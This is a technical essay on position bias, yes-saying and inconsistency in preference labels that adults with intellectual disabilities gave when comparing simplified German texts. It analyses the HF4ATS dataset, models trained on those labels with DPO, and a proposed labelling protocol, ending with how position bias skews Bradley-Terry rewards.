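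Preference labels on text involve much longer options than "Stog or Meeb". Two simplified news sentences contain dozens of syllables, and a respondent who hears them read aloud once can't remember the wording of the first until the end of the second. However, the odds per syllable can't be extrapolated to texts of that length, because a respondent doesn't need the wording and only has to remember that the first text was hard. Rubin's results point in the same direction. The wording with "usually satisfied" and "usually dissatisfied" showed no recency effect, even though these options have seven and eight syllables. Respondents only had to remember "satisfied" or its opposite.

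Written text also stays on the screen, so people can reread it. If recency bias comes from memory limits, it should be weaker with written text, but only among people who do reread. Someone who finds reading tiring may read each text once and then choose, comparing the second text with their memory of the first.

Sumner and colleagues expect the same bias in any adult whose working memory is overloaded, whether by lack of sleep, alcohol, multitasking or a disorder that affects memory, but they didn't test adults. The comparison with children doesn't imply that an adult with an intellectual disability answers like a child of some matching "mental age". Kumar and colleagues report that patients in secure services for people with intellectual disabilities, most of whom have a mild disability, read on average at about the level of a six- or seven-year-old. In everyday conversation, the children's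 recency bias had disappeared by age three. If reading age predicted the bias, adults with a mild disability should show almost none, which is hard to reconcile with Rubin's results.

### Adults without cognitive impairments

Adults in general often choose the first of two options rather than the last. Sumner and colleagues cite research showing this tendency, for example in people answering "heads" when asked "heads or tails?"

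Survey researchers have a theory that predicts people will tend to choose the first option when they read a list and the last when they hear it. The theory assumes that many people stop looking once they find an acceptable answer. Someone reading a list considers the first option properly, finds it acceptable and may not give the rest much thought. Someone listening to an interviewer can't dwell on the first option before hearing the second, and only the last option is followed by a silence in which to think about it.

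On this theory, the bias depends as much on the medium as on the person. An ordinary respondent who reads two texts on a screen may find the left-hand one good enough and choose it after only glancing at the other. If a device reads the same texts aloud, the same respondent may tend to choose the second. Laziness and forgetting could both lead listeners to choose the last text. Among readers, laziness would favour the first text and forgetting the last, so a reader who chooses the last text is more likely to have a memory problem than a listener who does.

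Opposite position biases can cancel out when a developer mixes labels from different groups. Suppose half the labels on equally good pairs come from people who choose the first text 60% of the time, and half from people who choose the second 60% of the time. Overall, respondents choose each position half the time, so the labels look unbiased even though every respondent was biased. Developers also can't assume that a position effect measured in ordinary respondents applies to people with intellectual disabilities, because its size and even its direction may differ.

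### Telling recency from side bias

In the German preference dataset labelled by adults with intellectual disabilities, respondents tended to choose the right-hand text. Because people normally read that text last, this tendency could be recency bias or side bias.

Services for people with developmental disabilities have long had to deal with side bias, because their staff often use paired-choice preference assessments to find out what a person likes. A staff member puts two items in front of the person, such as a biscuit and a toy car, and records which one they reach for. Staff pair every item with every other and rank the items by how often the person took them. The results are the same kind of data as preference labels for pairs of texts.

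Someone who always takes the item on the right produces a ranking that looks like indifference if the sides are balanced. With eight items there are 28 pairs, and each item appears in seven of them. Balancing the sides puts each item on the right three or four times, so the person takes it in 43% or 57% of its pairs. If the staff member instead puts a biscuit on the right in six of its seven pairs, the person takes it 86% of the time and it looks like a clear favourite.

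Both items stay in view, so forgetting the first one can't explain the side bias. The person may not have looked at both, may like both about equally, or may be reaching with the hand that is easier to move. Staff can test whether side overrides preference by putting something the person plainly loves on the neglected side and something they don't want on the other. A person who still takes the unwanted item isn't expressing a preference, but one who switches sides for the loved item does have preferences and uses the habit only when they have little preference between the items.

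Psychologists who study learning call the same habit position responding. In a typical task, a child must work out which of two objects earns a reward, and some children keep choosing one side. In an experiment that discouraged position responding, children with lower and higher IQs did not differ on any measure of how they tried out hypotheses, although earlier experiments had found differences. So an experimenter may mistake the habit for a lack of ability, and the habit may depend on how the task is set up.

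To separate side bias from recency in labels on text, the reading order has to vary independently of the side. Only swapping the texts between sides separates both biases from the content of the texts, but the right-hand text is still read last. A tablet could vary the order by showing the texts one at a time, each in its final place, and reading them aloud. It would start on the left for half of the pairs and on the right for the other half, then leave both texts on the screen for the choice.

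Let $h$ be the pull towards the right-hand side and $r$ the pull towards the text read last, both in log-odds. For two equally easy texts:

| Reading order | Text read last | Log-odds of choosing the right-hand text |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | Right | $h + r$ |
| Right, then left | Left | $h - r$ |

An ordinary side-by-side screen uses only the first row, so it gives only the sum of the two biases. With both rows, $h$ is half the sum of the two log-odds and $r$ is half their difference. Suppose a respondent chooses the right-hand text 70% of the time when it comes last and 40% of the time when it comes first. The log-odds are 0.85 and −0.41, so $h$ is 0.22 and $r$ is 0.63. This respondent has mostly a recency bias, with a small bias to the right. Someone with only a side bias would choose the right-hand text equally often in both rows.

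Putting one text above the other is simpler, but the result is less certain. If a respondent who used to choose the right-hand text now chooses the upper and lower texts equally often, the earlier bias was probably toward the right-hand side. If they now favor the lower text, the cause could be recency or the lower button being nearer to the thumb. Keeping the two buttons side by side at the bottom of the screen, and varying which button belongs to which text, would rule out the thumb explanation, but the respondent would have to keep track of which button goes with which text.

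A third layout shows the first text alone in the middle of the screen, then the second in the same place, and then two buttons whose sides vary at random. Because both texts appear in the same place, any preference for the second must come from the order. But the first text has disappeared by the time the respondent chooses, which is when the memory explanation predicts the strongest recency bias. The bias measured this way may well be larger than the bias in labels collected with the texts side by side, so it shouldn't be used to correct those labels.

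All three layouts assume that respondents read the texts in the intended order. Having a voice read each text aloud or hiding the second text until the first is finished makes this more likely. Respondents who have stopped paying attention won't follow the order even with these aids, and if they tap the right-hand button out of habit, their answers will show a side bias in every reading order.

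## A preference dataset labelled by people with intellectual disabilities

HF4ATS (Human Feedback for Automatic Text Simplification), which Gao and colleagues published in July 2025, is the German dataset in which respondents tended to choose the right-hand text. Fifteen adults with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities and four experts in text simplification chose between two simplified versions of the same sentence. The researchers put the texts on random sides and showed some pairs twice, so the data can be used to study response biases as well as preferences.

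### Making the pairs and collecting the labels

The original sentences came from Austrian Press Agency news. Three language models, trained on simplifications by professionals, each wrote 20 simpler versions of every sentence. Thirteen proficient German speakers with a background in computational linguistics then paired two versions by the same model, skipping sentences that had no suitable pair. They looked for versions that were correct, carried the same information and used different methods, such as splitting a sentence or deleting part of it. This produced 3,037 pairs from 8,000 sentences. The same speakers marked about 78% of the pairs as equal in information. In the rest, one text could be easier because it left more out.

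The respondents with intellectual disabilities were 27 years old on average and earned 10 euros an hour. The 15 sessions had one to ten people each. A coordinator read the instructions and consent form aloud, both in simplified language, and worked through some examples. Each person then labelled pairs alone on a tablet while the coordinator supervised. The text they chose turned light green, and they could go back to earlier pairs.

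Two of the experts, like the respondents with intellectual disabilities, did not see the original sentence. The other two saw it above the pair, and nobody knew that the conditions differed. With only four experts, comparing the two conditions gives only a rough check of whether seeing the original makes someone more consistent.

In a later evaluation under the same conditions, the experts labelled about 180 pairs an hour and the respondents with intellectual disabilities about 60. A minute per pair is enough time to read two short texts, so these respondents were probably not answering without reading. But the researchers had invited only the four most consistent respondents, and others may have worked differently.

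### The preference for the right-hand text

The training dataset contains 3,009 pairs with at least one label from each group. Because the texts were placed on random sides, people who ignore position should choose the left-hand text about half the time. The respondents with intellectual disabilities chose it 36.65% of the time and the experts 47.44%.

If position had no effect, the left-hand option would be chosen between about 48.2% and 51.8% of the time in 95 of 100 datasets of 3,009 labels. So even the experts seem to have chosen the right-hand option slightly more often. The other group's position bias was about five times as large, too large to plausibly be chance. A bias this large also reduces the reward differences a model can learn from the labels.

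The 36.65% excludes three respondents whom the researchers removed from the training data. They describe one as having an "overwhelming" preference for one side, which suggested to them that this person hadn't understood or followed the instructions. They don't give separate reasons for removing the other two, but they mention that they may not have invited back someone who admitted to struggling with the task.

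The average could also hide large differences among the remaining twelve. If three of them always chose the right-hand text and the other nine had no side preference, the group would choose the left-hand text 37.5% of the time, assuming everyone labelled the same number of pairs. The rate could be the same if all twelve moderately favoured the right. The researchers plot the left-hand rate for each person and note that some people consistently favoured one side, which fits a bias that varies between people better than one they all share equally.

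The study never varied the reading order independently of the side, so the lean could be side bias, recency bias or both.

### Agreement with oneself and with others

The researchers aimed to show each person 40 to 45 pairs a second time, with the sides drawn at random again. They measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed share of matching answers, $p_o$, with the share expected by chance, $p_e$:

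$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If both texts are equally likely to be chosen, $p_e$ is 0.5, so someone who chooses the same text on 65% of the repeat pairs has a kappa of 0.30. Someone who always taps on the right has a kappa of about 0, because the texts swap sides on about half of the repeats, so they choose the same text about 50% of the time.

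Kappa values are available for ten of the respondents with intellectual disabilities. They range from −0.045 to 0.300 and average 0.07, but each is imprecise because there were so few repeats. The four experts had kappas of 0.376, 0.420, 0.745 and 0.755, averaging 0.57. Seeing the original sentence doesn't seem to have mattered much, because the two experts who saw it had the highest and lowest kappas of the four.

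For agreement between people, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle more than two people and doesn't require everyone to have labelled every pair:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 again means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. The researchers calculated alpha separately for each language model's texts, using pairs that at least four people in the group had labelled. The values were 0.019, 0.003 and −0.016 for the respondents with intellectual disabilities, and 0.324, 0.248 and 0.536 for the experts.

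People who often contradict themselves will also contradict each other, even if they have the same tastes. Under simple assumptions, a group with identical tastes and an average kappa of 0.07 would have an alpha of only about 0.07. The observed alphas are a little lower, but the difference is too small to establish much about how varied the labellers' tastes were.

### Training language models on the labels

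Gao and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train each of the three language models twice, once on the labels from the respondents with intellectual disabilities and once on the experts' labels. They then tested the six resulting models in two ways.

One test was the win rate, the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model gives the higher score to the text a person chose. A model that has learned nothing about people's preferences should get about 0.5. In the other test, people compared new texts by the trained model with texts by the same model before this training. Each group judged 50 pairs per model, and only for models trained on its own labels. The four evaluators with intellectual disabilities were those with the highest kappas.

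| Language model | Source of the labels | Win rate | How often each of the four evaluators preferred the trained model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoLeo-Llama | People with intellectual disabilities | 0.52 | 36%, 40%, 56%, 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | People with intellectual disabilities | 0.51 | 40%, 30%, 38%, 50% |
| LeoLM-Mistral | People with intellectual disabilities | 0.44 | 42%, 48%, 58%, 40% |
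| DiscoLeo-Llama | Experts | 0.61 | 74%, 46%, 68%, 72% |
| Llama 3.1 | Experts | 0.61 | 60%, 30%, 54%, 56% |
| LeoLM-Mistral | Experts | 0.61 | 68%, 44%, 52%, 56% |

With about 300 held-out pairs per group, random guessing would usually score between 0.44 and 0.56. The three models trained on labels from people with intellectual disabilities scored within that range or at its edge, while the expert-trained models scored clearly above it.

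Part of the gap comes from the labels used for testing. If a person chooses the text they really prefer with probability $q$, their two answers to a repeat pair match with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which gives a kappa of $(2q-1)^2$. A kappa of 0.07 corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.63, and the experts' 0.57 to about 0.88. So even a model that predicted everyone's true preferences perfectly would match only about 63% of the labels from the respondents with intellectual disabilities. A win rate of 0.52 is still poor, but the best possible result is about 0.63 rather than 1.

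The comparisons of new texts are more informative. The researchers took a majority vote on each pair and tested whether the group preferred the trained model. None of the three models showed a significant gain among the evaluators with intellectual disabilities. Among the experts, DiscoLeo-Llama showed a significant gain, and LeoLM-Mistral did too when the researchers excluded one expert who disagreed with the other three.

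This test could detect only gains, but the results suggest a loss. The evaluators with intellectual disabilities chose the trained model's text in 262 of 600 comparisons, or 44%. Random tapping would usually give between 46% and 54%, and so would a habit of tapping on one side, because the texts were randomly assigned to sides. Two of the four evaluators chose the trained model's text in only 39% of their 150 comparisons each. So at least some evaluators were responding to the content of the texts, and they liked the texts less after training. The loss may be specific to these 150 pairs, which a single pair creator selected.

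Two automatic measures give some indication of what went wrong. The first is a German readability formula based on long words and sentence length, with scores from 4 (very simple) to 15 (very complex). The models averaged 6.2 before this training, 5.9 after training on labels from people with intellectual disabilities and 4.5 after training on experts' labels. The second is a text's similarity in meaning to a professional's simplification, which fell for all six models. The labels from people with intellectual disabilities therefore changed what the models wrote without making it much simpler by the formula. One would expect roughly this result from training on labels that are mostly noise, although a readability formula may miss what these readers find easy.

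The researchers also tested whether models trained on experts' labels could predict the choices of the four most consistent respondents with intellectual disabilities. The win rates were about 0.5, which they take as a sign that experts' preferences carry over poorly to this group. They may be right, but the result would have looked similar if the two groups had identical tastes. The four respondents had an average kappa of 0.17, so a perfect model would match about 71% of their labels, and these models were far from perfect even on the experts' own labels. With identical tastes, the expected win rate is about 0.56, which is hard to distinguish from 0.5 on a small set of pairs.

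The evaluators with intellectual disabilities never saw texts by the expert-trained models, so we don't know whether they would have preferred those texts to ones by models trained on their own group's labels. Showing them some would have been a more direct test.

### Possible reasons for the inconsistent labels

Gao and colleagues mention several possible reasons why training failed to capture the preferences of the respondents with intellectual disabilities. These respondents may have had more varied tastes than the experts, they lacked training in simplification, and some may have had trouble following the task. The researchers also report that respondents occasionally struggled to choose because the two texts were very similar or equally suitable. Position bias may also have contributed, since the left-hand rate shows it was present.

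A rough calculation shows how much of the inconsistency position bias could explain. Suppose a respondent has preferences as clear as an expert's but makes a share $\lambda$ of taps without regard to content (the lapse rate). Two answers to a repeat pair can match more often than chance only if both depend on content, which happens with probability $(1-\lambda)^2$. If $\kappa_0$ is the kappa without lapses, then

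$$\kappa = (1-\lambda)^2\,\kappa_0$$

A left-hand rate of 36.65% requires at least 27% of taps to be automatic taps on the right, since half of the remaining 73% is about 36.65%. With $\lambda = 0.27$ and the experts' $\kappa_0$ of 0.57, kappa would be about 0.31. The actual average was 0.07, which would require a lapse rate of about 65%. If the automatic taps were concentrated in a few people, the average kappa would be higher than 0.31, because everyone else would be as consistent as the experts.

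The net lean to the right is too small to explain the inconsistency, but habits in opposite directions could cancel out. If 46% of taps were automatic taps on the right and 19% were automatic taps on the left, that would match both the left-hand rate and the average kappa. Exact side rates for each respondent would show whether this happened, because people with a strong habit in either direction would have very uneven rates. The labels are public and include a field that marks which ones were used in training. Anyone can calculate the side rates from them if the files record which text was on the left.

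The inconsistency could also come from pairs in which neither text was easier for the people with intellectual disabilities. The experts' kappas show that most pairs contained a noticeable difference, but it may have been one that matters little to this group, such as a clumsy phrase. In the published figures, labels from a respondent who reads carefully but finds the texts equally easy look the same as labels from someone who taps without reading.

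Varied tastes are a weaker explanation. Someone with unusual tastes should still choose the same text when a pair is repeated, and most of these respondents did so about as often as chance would predict. The respondents may still differ in taste. One evaluator chose the trained LeoLM-Mistral's text 58% of the time and another only 40%, but with 50 comparisons each, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

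Difficulty with the task fits the low kappas well, and a related study provides some support for this explanation. Säuberli and colleagues tested readers with intellectual disabilities and found that comprehension questions were a more reliable measure than difficulty ratings. A respondent may therefore understand one text better than another without being able to say which, and respondents in HF4ATS had to make that judgement when they pressed the button. Comprehension questions on some of the pairs would have shown whether people tended to choose the text they had understood better.

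Several of these explanations are probably true. The other problems may partly cause the position bias, in which case clearer differences between the texts might reduce it.

Gao and colleagues propose having respondents judge one text at a time as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing two. A training method called KTO can use these labels. Respondents would have less to read, but the risk of yes-saying would return, since a person could approve of every text. The researchers suggest that splitting the existing pairs into single texts might already help, but a text that someone chose only because it was on the right would then count as desirable.

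Later work has not settled what caused the inconsistency. *Evaluating LLM-based Text Simplification for German* (Carrer, Säuberli and colleagues, 2026) tested simplifications by two systems, capito.ai and GPT-4o, with end users, experts and the editors who correct machine output. GPT-4o's versions improved users' comprehension, and the groups differed substantially in how they perceived and understood the texts. According to *Two papers on text simplification accepted at LREC 2026* (2026), the end users included people with and without cognitive impairments. The study is useful evidence on whether simplification works, but it doesn't explain the taps in HF4ATS. No later publication seems to have analysed the HF4ATS side rates person by person or repeated the labelling with new respondents.

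## Collecting the labels: question format, layout and session

A team that wants more consistent labels than those in HF4ATS has to decide how to word the question, what to put on the screen, how often to show each pair and who sits beside the respondent. Kooijmans, Mercera and colleagues reviewed 49 studies on questionnaires for people with intellectual disabilities and found 161 recommendations, or 74 after merging duplicates. They rated their confidence in each as high, moderate, low or very low.

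A high rating doesn't always mean anyone has tested the advice. For example, they put high confidence in the advice that interviewers should stick to the script, because they consider it self-evident. They also say that most of the recommendations come from clinical experience and researchers' interpretations, with the possible exception of some work on answer options.

| Recommendation | Confidence | Basis |
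|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions suit the largest share of people | High | Quantitative studies |
| Offer an "I don't know" option | High | Empirical studies and clinical practice |
| Prefer three points on a rating scale | High | Studies with many different designs |
| Include questions that detect bias | High | Several empirical studies |
| Let people practise the answer format | High | Accepted good practice |
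| Use a neutral interviewer | High | Mostly expert advice |
| Add pictures | Moderate | Plausible, with little testing |
| Don't repeat a question the person has answered | Moderate | Practice only, no test |
| Ask either/or questions instead of yes/no | Low | A 1995 review, and newer results conflict |
| Let someone help the respondent | Low | One study, with a risk of bias |

The studies cover questionnaires and interviews, mostly with people who have a mild intellectual disability or an IQ slightly above the range for one. Applying their advice to labels collected by tapping on a tablet is an extrapolation, even where the evidence is good.

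### Question format

More people can answer a yes/no question such as "Is the first text easier?" than any other format, including some people with severe disabilities. However, the format can lead to yes-saying, where people answer yes regardless of the question. A team can check for this by asking again with the two texts swapped, but each check adds a question.

Heal and Sigelman (1995), in *Response biases in interviews of individuals with limited mental ability*, recommended either/or questions with pictures to reduce yes-saying. An either/or question can't be answered "yes", but it can produce recency bias, as Rubin found. Asking respondents to tap one of two visible texts is also an either/or question, but it avoids some of this problem because they don't have to remember the options or say one aloud. If respondents are still biased, they will tap one side of the screen too often.

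Kooijmans and colleagues also list advice to avoid direct comparisons in questions because they complicate the language. A pairwise label always requires a direct comparison, but careful wording can remove other difficulties. Wilmot and MacFadyen (2024), in *Findings from a Cognitive Interview Study of Survey Questions*, interviewed 56 adults in the United States about how they understood survey questions. Thirty had an intellectual disability and answered for themselves, and 16 others answered on behalf of someone they knew. A few respondents didn't understand the word "difficulty", so the interviewers used "hard" and "easy". One man took the option "no difficulty" to mean "no", although he had heard the same options after every earlier question. The HF4ATS button, "I understand this text better", avoids both problems because it is a full sentence in everyday words.

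Gao and colleagues' proposal to judge one text at a time would remove the comparison. The training method they have in mind, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each text. Like DPO, it uses the logarithm of the ratio between a text's probability in the trained model and in the frozen copy. Call this $r$, and let $z$ be a reference level that reflects how far the trained model has moved from the copy overall. Training tries to raise

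$$\sigma(\beta(r - z)) \text{ for a desirable text}, \qquad \sigma(\beta(z - r)) \text{ for an undesirable one}$$

So the model becomes more likely to write texts like the desirable ones and less likely to write texts like the others, and the texts don't need to come in pairs.

Respondents would have half as much to read per label and nothing to hold in memory for comparison. But "Is this text easy?" is a yes/no question. Suppose a respondent says "yes" automatically to a share $a$ of texts, and otherwise approves of a text with probability $p$. The chance of a "yes" is then

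$$a + (1-a)\,p$$

With $a = 0.5$, a text that the respondent would sincerely approve of 80% of the time gets a "yes" 90% of the time, and one at 40% gets a "yes" 70% of the time, so the gap between the texts halves. If the respondent never says "no" automatically, every "no" is sincere, and a team could reasonably trust the "undesirable" labels more. KTO has separate weights for the two kinds of label, so it is easy to give the "undesirable" ones more weight, but weighting can't identify which "desirable" labels were sincere.

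A lenient reader, who finds nearly everything easy enough, also produces a long run of yeses. When people compare two texts, leniency cancels out because it applies to both, which is probably the best argument for keeping pairs. Single judgements also often fail to rank two texts. If a respondent would sincerely approve one text 80% of the time and the other 40% of the time, they give both the same verdict 44% of the time.

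Buttons marked "easy" and "hard" would at least remove the word "yes", though someone could still favour one button. Including a few plainly hard texts would show whether a respondent approves of everything. Without such checks, switching to KTO could replace a bias that a team can see in the side rates with one that it could mistake for satisfaction.

Researchers can also ask participants about the content of the text, as Säuberli and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions on a tablet. Someone has to write questions for each text, and the answers measure understanding rather than preference, so this is more practical as a check on some of the pairs than as a replacement for the labels.

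Simpler questions let more people take part. Kooijmans (2025), in the thesis *Why ask them?*, cites a study of adults with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities in which 83% responded to an accessible measure of loneliness, compared with 25% for a less accessible one. Making a labeling task easier may therefore lower average consistency, because people who previously would not have answered now give uncertain answers. The team can find out whether the new format is better by comparing the two formats among people who can use both.

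### Layout

Both texts should stay on the screen until the respondent chooses. Kooijmans and colleagues have moderate confidence in presenting questions and answers in writing to people who can read, because it puts less strain on memory. Removing the first text before showing the second would add that strain back. Keeping both makes the screen fuller, and some people may read only one text. A very quick tap is a sign of this.

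Short texts help too. One of Wilmot and MacFadyen's respondents asked the interviewer to repeat nearly every question, but could follow once the interviewer split the questions into smaller parts. Gao and colleagues used single sentences and removed simplifications longer than 30 words from the data they first trained their models on.

Single sentences can lose their context, though. In the news collection the researchers used, the sentence "But there are big differences" was paired with the simplification "Not every vanilla ice cream contains the same amount of air". The pair makes sense in the whole article but looks like a mistake on its own. The researchers tried to filter such pairs out of the training data by comparing the meanings of the two sentences. Asking people to compare longer passages would slow labelling and require them to remember more.

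The two texts should differ enough for a respondent to notice, so that they don't tap out of habit. But if all the pairs have large differences, the model learns nothing about finer choices. A mixture seems sensible, with enough obvious pairs to show whether a respondent is following the task.

#### Pictures and pointing

Pictures are harder to use when collecting preference labels than in an interview about hobbies, because no picture shows that a sentence is easy. In *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability*, Hollomotz used 36 picture cards to interview 29 adults with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities. Some people barely noticed the cards. One woman, who found it hard to think of words without the pictures, worked through them, pointing and saying "Like that … don't like that". But several people saw danger in a picture of a man opening an oven, which Hollomotz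 had not intended.

If only one text in a pair has a picture, the respondent may be choosing the picture. Both texts should therefore have the same illustrations or none. Pictures on the buttons are safer, provided people with intellectual disabilities have confirmed what the pictures mean. Tapping is preferable to answering aloud, and people who have trouble tapping could point while someone else records the choice.

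#### A button for "I can't choose"

A screen with only two buttons forces respondents to choose even when they have no preference. In one of Hollomotz's interviews, a man contradicted himself after saying he didn't know what a character in a picture story should do about a stranger's invitation. When the interviewer asked whether the character could go and listen to the stranger's music, the man said "Yeah". When asked "Or should he not go?", he replied "Not go". Hollomotz attributes the contradiction to the interviewer, who should perhaps have stopped after the first answer.

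Suppose a respondent finds the two texts equally easy in 30 of 100 pairs and taps the right-hand button by habit in those pairs. With two buttons, 30% of the labels come from habit. If the respondent uses a third button, for ties, in half of those pairs, 15 of the remaining 85 labels come from habit, or about 18%.

It is uncertain whether people would use the button that often. The children in Mehrani and Peterson's experiments hardly ever said they didn't know. Wilmot and MacFadyen's respondents gave no answer more often than they said "don't know", and some described their experiences instead of choosing an option. One man asked, "Can I use two words?", because he thought two of the options were true.

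"Both the same" describes the texts, whereas "I don't know" may mean that the respondent didn't understand them. Separate buttons would distinguish these answers but bring the total to four. The preference for three options comes from rating scales, but it is still a reason to be cautious about adding a fourth. A single third button marked "I can't choose" is simpler, and a helper can ask what the person meant on a few pairs. The main risk is that someone presses it to finish quickly, and the team can spot this if they press it even when the difference is obvious. DPO needs a winner and a loser, so the team would have to leave pairs marked "I can't choose" out of training or use a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties.

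### Order and its cost

The four evaluators with intellectual disabilities in HF4ATS labelled about 60 pairs an hour, so each extra showing of a pair takes about a minute. That minute adds only 17 cents in pay, but finding respondents is harder. Wilmot and MacFadyen took much longer to recruit than they had expected because disability organisations, often including their governing boards, first examined the study closely.

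An hour is enough to show 60 different pairs once each, on random sides, or 30 pairs in both left-right orders. To compare the two methods, suppose a respondent taps the right side automatically 30% of the time and otherwise chooses the easier text 80% of the time. They will choose the easier text 86% of the time when it is on the right and 56% when it is on the left, an average of 71%.

If the team shows each pair in both orders and keeps only the pairs where both answers favor the same option, it keeps about 54% of them. Assuming the two answers are independent, 89% of the remaining labels are right.

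| Design for one hour | Different pairs | Result for this respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair once, random sides | 60 | 60 labels, 71% right |
| Each pair both ways, keep matching answers | 30 | About 16 labels, 89% right |
| 50 pairs, 10 of them twice | 50 | 50 first labels, 71% right, plus 10 checks of consistency |

The amount of information in a label that is right with probability $q$ is

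$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

measured in bits. A label that is always right carries 1 bit about which text is easier, and one that is right half the time carries none. The 60 single labels carry about 8 bits in total, and so do the 16 cleaner ones. So for this respondent, showing everything twice makes the labels look much better without adding information, and the model sees a narrower range of texts.

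For training, it is usually better to show most pairs once and repeat a minority to check whether the person's choices depend on the texts. Showing every pair both ways makes more sense when pairs are scarce or when the team needs a reliable answer about each one.

Each model's text should appear on the right in exactly half of the pairs, which has no downside. In a test with 50 pairs, random placement will usually put the new model's text on the right between 18 and 32 times. A respondent who always taps on the right would then appear to prefer the new model 36% to 64% of the time. Fixing the split at 25 and 25 makes this 50%. Balancing the sides prevents such a habit from favouring either model, but the habit still shrinks the measured difference between them.

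In HF4ATS, the two texts were swapped in a random selection of the repeated pairs. Swapping them in exactly half would be better. Someone who always taps on the right will choose the same text again on every repeat with unchanged sides and on none with swapped sides, while someone who taps at random will do so about half the time on both.

Hollomotz also repeated questions with the options in reverse order, but only after a doubtful answer. This works in conversation, but it can't show how common the bias is, because answers that seemed fine aren't checked the same way.

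Repeating a question can suggest that the first answer was wrong, and Kooijmans and colleagues list advice against it. Repeating a pair on a tablet among many new ones probably creates less pressure than having an interviewer ask again. The team can still explain beforehand that some pairs will repeat and that this doesn't mean anyone made a mistake.

### Practice, breaks and helpers

Practice should show whether the respondent can do the task, not just press the buttons. A team can start with a pair in which one text is plainly easier, show it again later with the sides swapped, and then show two identical texts to introduce the "I can't choose" button. If the respondent chooses the same side both times the first pair is shown, the helper should explain the task again. The review by Kooijmans and colleagues includes advice not to exclude people in advance because of their IQ, so a practice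 task is a fairer test of who can take part than IQ.

Respondents must also know that they can stop. Wilmot and MacFadyen's interviewers had a set of questions for anyone whose ability to consent was in doubt, including what the person could do if they wanted to stop partway through. The answer is better evidence of understanding than a "yes" to "Do you understand?", which could be yes-saying.

#### Length and breaks

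An hour is probably too long for one labelling session. Wilmot and MacFadyen's interviews lasted about that long, and many people never reached the last of the 16 questions because they were tired or time had run out. Hollomotz usually split each interview into two parts of 30 to 60 minutes, a week apart, and stopped when the person was tired of talking. Interviews don't establish how long people can label texts, but half an hour is a cautious starting point.

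The order of the pairs should differ for each respondent. Otherwise the same pairs always come last, when people are tired, and slower respondents never label them. The repeated pairs should be spread over the session, because if they all come at the end, the team can't tell tiredness from inconsistency. Longer runs of taps on one side, or much faster taps, in the last ten minutes are a sign that the session should have ended earlier.

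#### Who sits beside the respondent

The strongest evidence about helpers comes from the Dutch trial in Kooijmans's thesis. Satisfaction scores rose when a care worker helped but not when a stranger did. People comparing two news sentences have less reason to please a carer than people rating their own care, but a carer can still influence the labels by pausing at a hard word, pointing or looking pleased.

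Keeping everyone else out of the room would exclude people who need help. Wilmot and MacFadyen normally asked relatives to leave, but one respondent felt more confident with a relative present, and the relative explained the questions with concrete examples. However, people who were given an example tended to base their answers on it and not on the rest of their experience. A helper who says "Choose this one if the words are shorter" changes what the label measures.

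According to Kooijmans and colleagues, clinicians and researchers almost always feel free to read questions aloud, even when the manual doesn't mention it. For text pairs, a recorded or synthetic voice is safer because it reads both texts the same way. A neutral person can help with the tablet and explain the task from a script. The team should tell respondents that their carers won't see their answers, and record which labels involved help so it can compare them with the rest.

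Hollomotz generally discarded an interview answer if the person had only said "yes" or "no" or picked an option from a list, unless something else supported it, such as a reason or an enthusiastic nod. This standard would exclude nearly every preference label. It is too strict for training data, because a model can learn from many uncertain labels, while an interviewer needs to understand one person. But a helper could ask on every tenth pair what made the other text harder, and respondents who don't speak much could point to the hard word. This would give a small set of labels with some evidence that they reflect the text.

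### A short protocol

No study has tested the following steps together. They combine the better-supported advice with inexpensive precautions. A team should try them with a few people with intellectual disabilities before collecting labels from the whole group.

1. Show two short texts side by side until the respondent chooses. Put "I understand this text better" under each, and add a third button marked "I can't choose".
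2. Practise with an obvious pair, the same pair with its sides swapped, and a pair of identical texts. Explain how to stop, and ask the respondent to repeat this in their own words.
3. Plan two sessions of about 30 minutes on different days, with a break whenever the respondent wants one. At a minute per pair, each session has room for 25 different pairs and five repeats.
4. Put each model's texts on the left and the right equally often. Over the two sessions, swap the sides in five of the repeats and leave them unchanged in the other five.
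5. Use a recorded voice for anyone who wants to listen, starting on the left for half of the pairs and on the right for the rest.
6. Have a neutral helper follow a script, and keep carers out of view of the screen unless the respondent asks for them.
7. On every tenth pair, ask the respondent to explain the choice or point to a hard word.
8. With each label, save both texts, their sides, the reading order, the time taken, the place in the session, whether the pair was a repeat and any help given.

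## What position bias and yes-saying do to a Bradley-Terry reward

The Bradley-Terry model needs an extra term to describe a respondent who leans towards one position. Let $\gamma$ be the respondent's sensitivity, which is how strongly their choices follow a difference in quality, and let $b$ be the position effect:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first chosen})}{P(\text{second chosen})} = \gamma\,(s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{second}}) + b$$

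If two texts are equally good, their scores cancel and only $b$ remains. Someone who then chooses the second text 75% of the time has a $b$ of $\ln(0.25/0.75)$, about −1.10. It is often easier to use $D$, the chance of choosing the first of two equally good texts minus the chance of choosing the second. In general $D = \tanh(b/2)$, so here $D$ is −0.5. "First" can mean the text read first or the text on the left, so the same algebra covers recency bias and side bias.

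In *DIAL*, a method for combining comparisons by people and by language models, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) credit the order term to work from 1977. But ordinary reward models and DPO leave this term out, and the resulting damage depends on how the team ordered the texts.

### Unbalanced order

Suppose two systems write equally easy texts, and the respondent above compares them. By accident, system A's text comes second in 60% of the pairs. A then wins

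$$0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.55$$

of the comparisons. A fit without $b$ turns this into a score gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20, although there is no real gap at all. More labels make the problem worse, in a sense. With 100 labels, a 55% win rate could easily be chance. With 1,000, it would pass the usual test of statistical significance, and the team would have good-looking evidence for a difference that doesn't exist.

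In a reward model, the false gap appears as an effect of any text feature that correlates with position. If the labelling tool tends to put the longer text on the right, people who habitually tap the right side will choose longer texts more often, and the reward will rise with length.

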